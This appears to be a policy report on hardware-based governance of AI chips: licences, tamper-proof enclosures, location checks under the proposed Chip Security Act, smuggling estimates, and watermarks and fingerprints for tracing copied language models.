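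The most important secret key stays with the licensor. A smuggler who extracted a key from a chip could use it to defeat a location check, but not to forge a licence. The smuggler would have to tamper with the checking circuits instead. If all chips trusted the same licensor, though, anyone who stole its key could license every chip. If the licensor lost the key and had no backup, it couldn't renew any chip's licence.

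In RAND's "offline licensing" scheme, a chip without a licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance rather than stop completely. The 10,000 chips in the example would then take almost eight years to reach the EU threshold instead of 29 days.

Suppose a regulator wants to review the company's training run before it reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the licence counts operations, the regulator can give each chip an allowance of 10<sup>21</sup>, and the company, running its chips at 40% utilisation, has to renew the licence after 29 days. If the licence counts days, the regulator has to assume that the chips might run at full speed and reach the threshold in 11.6 days. An 11-day licence would be safe, but the company would have done only 38% of the permitted work when it expired, and would need nine licences for its 90-day run. Counting operations is less disruptive, but it requires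 a meter that the owner can't alter.

### A processor in a sealed box

A meter or licence has a fixed purpose, but regulators may later want to check something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system, called a flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check them against rules and sign statements about what it found.

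FlexHEGs could solve the problem of adding up readings from thousands of meters. The guarantee processors would exchange authenticated records, then produce a joint statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, without having to reveal the exact number or anything about the model's design. They could also show that nobody had trained a model above the limit on a particular set of devices.

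Owners could use a flexHEG only to prove claims, not to block anything. If they or a government chose enforcement, the processor could, for example, require capability tests during training and stop the run if a model scored too high. The rules would be part of the processor's firmware. The chip's owner, a group of states or somebody in between could control them, and whoever did would presumably hold the keys for signing new versions of the firmware. The processor could also block the chip if the owner failed to install an update every, say, three months.

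If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys, so the device could no longer sign statements. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. One of its options would destroy the chip if the power failed, so that attackers couldn't disable the sensors by cutting the power. The chips would then need power during shipping, and a dead battery could destroy a product worth tens of thousands of dollars.

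### What already works

Ansari used published research to rate 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear way to be built.

| Function | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Counters on the H100, which don't resist tampering |
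| Limits on connections | Speculative on the chip, near-term for limits imposed from outside it | Fast connections within groups of chips, but no enforced limit |
| Operating licences | Requires R&D if they must resist determined attackers | Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Open-source designs for security chips that engineers could adapt |
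| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

Intel On Demand shows that a company can sell hardware whose features depend on a licence, but not that the licence would survive physical tampering. CNAS suggests starting with a simple licence that manufacturers could add to exported chips through a firmware update, then improving the hardware in later generations. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

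The memo's goal was to demonstrate "compelling prototypes" of flexHEGs by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed them as having no working prototypes, though that rating would not have reflected a very recent or unpublished one.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious. They expect that people will be able to circumvent both security features on AI chips and separate monitoring devices until much more research is done. Existing hardware has a poor record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after a chip leaves the factory. By the paper's estimate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

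Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate devices that data centres could attach to the chips they already have. Specialists could design these for security alone, whereas an AI chip also has to be fast. But the most thorough devices would have to monitor all the traffic between chips, which would require redesigned networking equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't currently verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort.

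A chip's security might not have to be perfect. Ansari points out that a government laboratory could cut open a chip and rewire its circuits, but that doing this to thousands of chips would make little economic sense. If tampering left visible damage, inspectors could check a sample of the chips. A backdoor added at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

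### Who could switch the chips off?

Many governments would be reluctant to buy chips that another government could disable. Suppose a country imports 10,000 chips with 11-day licences, then has a trade dispute with the country that issues the licences. If the issuer stops renewing them, the chips will slow to 1% of their normal speed within 11 days, disrupting any hospital or company software that depends on them. An attack on the licensing service could have the same effect, even if nobody intended to punish the importer. Ansari considers this power over other countries the main objection to remote disabling, ahead of the technical problems.

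Nvidia has objected on security grounds, saying in August 2025 that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). CNAS replies to this kind of concern that operating licences require neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. Buyers could know about the mechanism, and outside experts could examine it. That deals with the secrecy, but the chip would still have an off-switch, and attackers would have a strong reason to look for flaws in it.

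Offline licences help with some of this. A licence is a small signed file, so the owner could carry it to a data centre with no internet connection, and nobody would need remote access to the chips. But the licensor could still refuse to sign the next one. Longer licences would give an importer more time to respond, but they would also help smugglers. With a 90-day licence, a smuggler with the 10,000 chips in the example could finish the training run before the chips slowed down.

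Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. The country under inspection would use a few of its own chips to approve licences, and the inspecting country would monitor all communication with those chips. This removes most of the potential for coercion, though sabotage of the approving chips would still be a risk, so the researchers suggest keeping backups in secure places. The arrangement also removes the automatic penalty, so inspectors who found a violation would have to respond with sanctions or other ordinary measures.

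Another proposal is to divide the power among several key holders. How well this works depends on how many of them have to sign. Suppose five countries each hold a key:

- If all five must sign, any one of them can stop the chips, which makes coercion easier than with a single licensor.
- If three must sign, it takes three refusals to stop the chips, but three countries could also approve a use that the other two consider dangerous.
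- If one signature is enough, a single country can keep the chips running, including for a smuggler.

Three out of five seems the most reasonable of these, but Ansari lists practical problems such as how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys and what to do when one doesn't respond. The chips could instead keep running unless three countries signed an order to stop them. This would prevent a failed renewal from shutting down a data centre, but a smuggler could keep the chips offline so that they never received the order.

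A third reply is to use FlexHEGs, with rules that a quorum of states agrees on beforehand. A country could then read the rules before buying the chips, and no official would have to approve each use. But if the chips need a new firmware version every three months, the states that sign it can still change the rules or withhold the update, and a majority could use this power against a minority.

Petrie and colleagues suggest permanently allowing some workloads, with no way for anyone to forbid them later. This might be the best protection for an importing country, provided the chips kept running those workloads after a missed update. The states would have to agree on which workloads are harmless. A simple rule would be to allow any workload on a small enough group of chips, but this would become less safe as developers got better at training models across many small groups.

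### Foster's licensing plan

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill on chip exports. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

Foster later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which, as Infobae notes, would help locate diverted chips but not disable them. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

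Foster also said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the Chip Security Act's measures. Those measures concern location, so the remark is not evidence that Nvidia could build a secure licensing system.

The bill's effect would depend on when the chip checks its licence. A check at start-up would cover even a laboratory that keeps its chips off the internet, while a check before joining an outside network might not. Neither would necessarily interrupt a chip that was already running. The licence could stop a 90-day training run partway through only if it expired while the chip was in use, which would give importing countries more reason to worry about who renews it.

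## Who requires location checks on chips, and what are the objections?

No US law yet requires exported AI chips to report their location. Nvidia has begun to require location reports from some overseas customers, and Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require the government to mandate location checks or another form of monitoring. How useful these measures are depends partly on how many chips smugglers take to China, and estimates vary widely.

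### How many chips reach China

Smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, according to one estimate repeated in Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. Those chips would provide roughly 6% of China's capacity for running AI models and 10% of its capacity for training them. Higher estimates would raise those shares to 30% and 40%. The research group Epoch AI thought smuggled chips made up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

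A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year at that rate. This is close to the 140,000 estimate, but the match may be a coincidence, because the price is a rough guess and the figures cover different periods.

Trade records show much less smuggling. C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, looked for shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips. It found $13.4 million worth that had passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, just over 1% of the Financial Times figure. Smugglers have good reason not to name the chips in their paperwork, and C4ADS warns that the true amount could be far higher.

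Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By October 2026, Infobae reported, the company was saying instead that officials and journalists had found only a negligible amount compared with the computing power China already had. That may be true of the chips that have been found, but it doesn't account for undetected smuggling. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine US controls. By its estimate, the profits from three cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget.

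In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was a co-founder of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The indictment alleges that the men replaced equipment they had already shipped with non-working replica servers that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly pretended to be an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection.

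If the allegations are true, the case shows that an inspector can check every serial number and still miss the diversion. A replica would fail a ping-based check because it doesn't contain the real chip's secret key.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act's sponsors want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a detailed version in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers AI chips in certain export-control categories, computers that contain them and close equivalents, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any chip inside the United States.

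Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the Secretary names. The term suggests something inside the chip, but the text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

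- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips (a US-based company must also show that it keeps them under secure control);
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

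An exporter could therefore comply without using pings. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Norway might only have to file statements, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept both pings and inspections.

Under the amendment, the Commerce Department must start studying possible mechanisms on the day the Act becomes law, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. If the president signed the Act on 20 December 2026, the report would be due in mid-July 2027 and the proposed regulations in mid-September, leaving only about three months to collect comments and write the final rule.

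The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone who designs, sells or ships the chips to supply that information. This record could serve as the register for a ping system.

The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of destinations of concern. This would cover chips that stop responding as well as those with signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, so they would not have to report every chip that breaks.

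One clause of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do outside an approved area. The clause doesn't prohibit these features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, overstates the clause by saying that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the first rules would probably rely on the keys and software that chips already have.

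The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### How the bill changed

The bill was stricter when its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives circulated a redraft, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which marked its changes against the original.

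| | Introduced, May 2025 | Redraft, July 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days |
| What each chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | The same, but audits and company certifications can count | Any accepted mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | The Secretary may require reports of failed checks |
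| Further study | Includes checking what chips compute and altering chips acquired illegally | Concentrates on tampering and diversion | Concentrates on tampering and diversion |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026. Like the later amendment, it could be satisfied by on-site audits, legal statements or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It still required chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to a congressional summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The reporting duty therefore seems to have become optional between March and June.

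Bloomberg Law reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, which normally produces no count, though some accounts give the vote as 42–0. IAPS calls the vote unanimous, which could be true of a voice vote if nobody objected. The 42–0 figure may come from confusion with a different bill. The same committee voted 42–2 in January to advance the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

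The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the March version to cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This would pay for ten BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO's list doesn't include investigating failed location checks, and the ten employees could hardly do that too if the checks wrongly flagged 1,000 chips a year.

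CBO also expected the cost of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which a federal requirement on private companies counts as expensive. This estimate excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because they would be a condition of an export licence, which US law treats as separate from such requirements.

An earlier draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would have attached the Act to the previous year's defence bill, but Congress didn't enact it. In 2026 senators added the Act to their version of that year's bill. The White House had not endorsed it by November, although officials had begun working with Congress on related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

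By 4 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made minimal changes, but nobody had yet published the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

### What Nvidia has said and done

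Nvidia opposed location checks in 2025. After sponsors introduced the Act, Chinese authorities asked whether Nvidia's chips were secure, and the company replied that they had no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer points out that location checks based on timing don't require a kill switch or a backdoor. Nvidia also worried that foreign customers who believe the US government can access its chips might buy different ones.

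When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software in December 2025, it did not say whether the location estimates would help against smuggling, according to Infobae. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, told Congress that the Act's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia privately told him otherwise but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

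Political pressure increased in November 2026, when Huang stepped down for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it follows export laws and will cooperate. On 30 November, three days before Huang appeared at a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it was making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas neoclouds.

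The software would let these companies show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board.

Most public information about Fleet Intelligence comes from Nvidia, including the number of chips it covers and the claim that it can verify their location. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. This supports the claim that Nvidia could build a tracking system, but it doesn't show how often Fleet Intelligence gets a location wrong or how well it works when an owner tries to cheat.

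The new requirement also covers only some buyers. A smuggler who buys servers through a reseller or shell company may never deal with Nvidia as a neocloud customer. Because Nvidia would be checking its own customers, a regulator would probably want the right to test the system and see failed checks as well as successful ones.

### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

Several methods could replace pings. In an IAPS guide, Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald use their own judgment to rate methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year.

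| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access to the site | How a smuggler might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | High | Novel | Not invasive | Copy a key, capture a landmark or divert chips before installation |
| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive | Show replicas or move chips after the visit |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, during setup | Replace the video feed |
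| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive | Stage the tour or fake the video |
| Random return request | High | Novel | Relatively invasive | Send a replica or swap serial numbers |

Pings are the only method that can check thousands of chips every day without anybody visiting the data centre. They were also the cheapest method in CSET's September 2026 assessment, according to Infobae's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The same article describes them as the hardest to evade. But pings can't find a chip in a warehouse, and their high rating is based more on how they should work than on a long record of use.

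On-site inspections have a longer record, but they depend on an accurate list of the chips that should be at each site. BIS's shipment records don't show which chips remain there, and most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for it. A group of specially approved data centres must keep one and report twice a year, and IAPS suggests extending that duty to others. To catch replicas like those in the Super Micro indictment, IAPS recommends that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, switch the equipment on and look for altered labels. Having a working chip sign a challenge would be a stronger test than reading its serial number.

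Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially since AI can now generate convincing footage in real time. IAPS proposes fixed cameras that sign their recordings with a key and are placed so that each camera would be filmed by another if someone tampered with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to watch nuclear material. During a video tour, the auditor could rule out a prepared recording by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. However, a smuggler could still give a live tour of a room full of replicas.

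In a random return request, BIS picks a chip by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

Suppose a buyer has diverted 100 of its 1,000 chips and BIS asks for 30 at random. If the buyer can return only the chips it still has, the chance that BIS picks at least one missing chip is about:

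1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%

If only 10 chips were missing, the chance of detection would fall to about 26%, so return requests are much better at finding large diversions than small ones. A smuggler might also fly a chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within 48 hours. IAPS suggests requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to hide where the package came from. BIS would need secure storage and trained staff at each embassy, so IAPS recommends starting with a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

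All of these checks could fail as the IAEA's inspections did in Iraq in the late 1980s, when inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. A chip inspector who visits only registered data centres could likewise miss chips held elsewhere. IAPS would use pings first, then video or a visit when something looks wrong.

Another option is to secure chips during shipping, which location pings cover poorly. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and tags that staff attach at the point of sale. Digital shipping documents would make forged paperwork harder to use.

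### Is the technology ready?

The chip industry says Congress is acting without enough evidence. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law calls geolocation technologies brittle and untested at scale. The criticism has some merit, because a failure rate that seems unremarkable in a demonstration could produce more cases than investigators can handle across a large fleet of chips, and a delayed delivery can cost a customer more than the check itself.

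Supporters reply that even an imperfect check would give BIS useful leads, a point AI Frontiers also makes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues they would still deter large projects because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

The June 2026 text partly meets the industry's objection by giving the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and letting it choose audits instead of pings. The Department could use that time to run a trial in real data centres, with people trying to cheat, and publish the error rates. Without such a trial, a rule that relied on pings alone would be hard to justify, but audits need not wait for one because BIS already knows how to do them.

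### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. The government would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support collapsed because of the danger of deliberately weakening security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law uses this history to argue against the Chip Security Act. Any feature that lets an outsider contact a chip gives attackers something new to probe, and a flaw in firmware that every exported chip shares could affect data centres around the world.

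However, the Clipper chip was designed to give a third party access to private conversations, while a location check doesn't need access to the owner's data. The landmark identifies which chip replied and measures how long the reply took. The check can also use signing keys that Nvidia already puts in its chips. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity.

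The comparison is still useful as a warning about design, because software that answers pings could contain bugs, and a later update could give it more powers. The safest version would do very little beyond signing the challenge, and its code would be open to inspection by independent researchers. Congress could also turn the clause on kill switches into an actual prohibition, which would make its supporters' claim true.

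CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticised an earlier draft for not saying how to verify a chip's location if attackers had broken the protected part of the processor, or what penalty users would face for faking the signals. The June text allows the final rule to require reports of tampering and treats violations of the Act as export-control violations, but it leaves the Commerce Department to choose a fallback check.

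### Privacy, Beijing and lost sales

Buyers may also object to telling a foreign government where their computers are. Timing a reply gives only an approximate location, but the Secretary's record could list the actual site and user of every covered chip. That would be sensitive for a company building a secret product or a government running a defence project. A hacker who stole the record would also learn where much of the world's AI computing is located.

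A system could keep much less data. To rule out diversion to China, a landmark only has to establish that a chip is within a certain distance, and it could send BIS the pass result without the measurements. The June text requires the Secretary to clarify how the rules would work in countries with strict laws on privacy or on storing data domestically. It doesn't limit what the record may contain or how long BIS may keep it, and firm limits would probably reassure buyers more than this clarification.

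China's government has repeatedly denounced the Act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times. Its questions about backdoors may have been partly meant to discourage companies from buying American chips, but a buyer in any country could reasonably ask the same questions. Nvidia could answer them more convincingly by letting outsiders test the software than by repeating that it is safe.

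The commercial worry is that buyers will turn to other suppliers, such as China's Huawei. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind American companies in quality and scale, according to Transformer, which limited the immediate risk. But countries that expect to buy chips for decades might support a competitor now to avoid American monitoring later. China itself is a smaller part of this worry than it was. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland.

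Location checks could also increase chip sales if they lead the US government to approve more exports. The June text requires the Commerce Department to tell Congress whether chips with these mechanisms should face looser rules in some countries. Six companies that track sensitive shipments say the Act would make American chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though tracking companies might also gain business from it. The promise of higher sales would be more believable if the Department said in advance how much faster it would approve buyers who accepted the checks.

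Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on neoclouds weakens the argument that tracking would reduce overseas sales, since a company that expected to lose those customers would be reluctant to require it. But Nvidia announced the decision under heavy political pressure, so its customers' behaviour over the next year will be better evidence.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Location checks also miss Chinese companies that use chips remotely. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* describes how a nonprofit called Unemployment Labs examined AI models that Chinese companies had published. Training starts from random numbers whose pattern depends partly on how many processing units the chip has, and traces of that pattern remain in the finished model. In six models from four companies, the traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow companies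 to export to China.

The researchers had tested their method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct for all of them. They estimated that two of the Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months.

The traces show what kind of chip trained a model, but not where the chip was. Smugglers may have taken some of the Blackwells to China, and others may have been in places where their owners were allowed to have them. The Wall Street Journal reported that a data centre in Malaysia had 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Those chips would pass a location check if they were in Malaysia when they responded to its pings.

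US officials have started to regulate remote access separately. Since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has, according to Kasanmascheff. The AI Overwatch Act contains further restrictions on remote access.

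These rules don't make location checks redundant. More Chinese companies will probably try to rent chips abroad if pings make smuggling harder, and smuggling will become more attractive if remote access becomes harder. When chips are rented, regulators can question the cloud company and the company can cut off a customer, but neither can reach a smuggled chip in Shanghai.

IAPS proposes auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, to check who is using the chips. It rates these audits as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. An auditor would have to look at business records, which a ping does not reveal, and a customer could still use a shell company to hide its identity. IAPS therefore recommends checking who owns a customer before selling it chips, particularly when the order doesn't fit the customer's stated business.

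## How can a model be marked so that copies can be recognised?

A developer that wants to recognise copies of its model can put a mark in the model before releasing it, or look for features that a copy would share with the original. Chip rules can't show where a model came from, because a stolen model can run on chips that pass every location check.

One reason to mark a model is to trace leaks. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. It turned out to be a private model that a company had shared with early customers. A different mark in each customer's copy would have shown whose copy had leaked. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions this leak and a case about credit and licensing, in which the makers of Llama3-V built it from another team's model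 without saying so. They withdrew it after outsiders compared how the two models answered questions.

Customers and regulators may also want to know which model they are dealing with. According to China AI Dispatch's *the base layer*, a Brazilian municipal IT company presented a blend of Chinese open-weight models as its own work. A company could also get a regulator's approval for one model and then run a cheaper one. Model names are little help. Cisco's *models dont have passports* points out that a name identifies who released a model but not everything that went into it.

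### A pattern in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. The developer chooses a secret string of bits, b, and a secret grid of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight w in one layer of the model by the matching number in that bit's row, then adds up the results:

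b<sub>j</sub> = 1 if Σ<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ji</sub>w<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a tiny model has three weights, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the first row of X is 1, 2, −1. The total is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the first bit is 0. If the developer wants a 1, training has to adjust the weights until the total is no longer negative.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which normally measures only how badly the model does its task. Uchida and colleagues added a second term that measures errors in the mark:

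E = E<sub>0</sub> + λE<sub>R</sub>

E<sub>R</sub> = −Σ<sub>j</sub> [b<sub>j</sub> log y<sub>j</sub> + (1 − b<sub>j</sub>) log(1 − y<sub>j</sub>)]

Here E<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary loss, and y<sub>j</sub> is the total for row j converted to a number between 0 and 1. E<sub>R</sub> is close to zero when every y<sub>j</sub> is close to its chosen bit, and grows as the y<sub>j</sub> values move away from their bits. The setting λ, which was 0.01 in the experiments, controls how much the mark counts compared with the task. A neural network usually has many combinations of weights that do the task about equally well, so training can find one that also contains the mark.

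The researchers put a 256-bit mark in a model that classified small images. The marked model had an error rate of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one, so the mark did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The researchers could still read all 256 bits after removing 65% of the model's weights. If each bit read from an unrelated model is like a coin toss, the chance that all 256 match is 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>.

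Reading this mark requires the suspected copy's weights. These are easy to get if somebody has posted the model online, but a thief who sells access to a stolen model can keep them private.

### Secret questions

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, found a way to test a copy without inspecting its internals. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and included the images in training until the model had memorised the labels. The owner could then send the same images to a suspected copy and count how many of the labels it returned.

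The marked models gave the chosen label for all 100 images. An unmarked model did so for 7% of them when it had ten categories, and 1% when it had 100. Marking barely changed accuracy on ordinary pictures. Marks included from the start of training also held up well when the researchers trained the models further. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and one kind of retraining removed many of them.

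For a language model, the secret is a question with a prearranged answer. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) put such marks in 11 models and tested them in 51 fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning, the most common way to adapt a finished model, means training it further on new data.

Choosing good questions is difficult. A model can easily memorise a string of random characters, but whoever runs a stolen copy can spot the string and refuse to answer. An ordinary question with a random answer is harder to spot, but teaching the model hundreds of these makes it worse at other tasks.

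In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) marked models using ordinary questions with sensible but unusual answers. Their program ranks the words the model might produce next, skips the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. Earlier methods could add a few hundred marks at most, but this one let them put 24,576 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, without a significant drop in performance.

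A developer needs so many marks because a test may reveal the question it uses, and others running stolen copies can then block that question. Tracing leaks requires even more marks. If three customers compared their copies, they could find the questions on which the copies disagreed and refuse to answer them. Nasery and Hayase's team therefore gave each mark to a random 24.3% of the copies, so that any three would have some marks in common.

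With 2,048 marks, each copy would contain about 500, and three colluding customers would share about 29 that they could not find by comparing their copies. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of those 29. In simulations with 2,048 customers, the method almost always identified at least one of the three when there were more than 2,048 marks.

### Features that nobody inserted

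A developer can't add a mark to a model that is already public, but may be able to recognise copies by a fingerprint, a distinctive property that the model already has. (Many researchers call inserted marks fingerprints too, so the title of a paper may not show which kind it is about.)

Some fingerprints are in a model's weights. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that checks whether two models have a common origin by comparing first their designs, then their weights. For example, it checks how similar the representations of different words are within each model. This pattern depends on the original training run and survives fine-tuning, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

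The tool classifies models as related if their design specifications are identical, without looking at their weights. This seems risky as evidence, because the same article says that many unrelated models now use the same designs. A regulator should insist that the weights be compared.

The traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models are also fingerprints, but they identify the hardware. They survive because some weights, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data, keep their random starting values. The Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an older H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.

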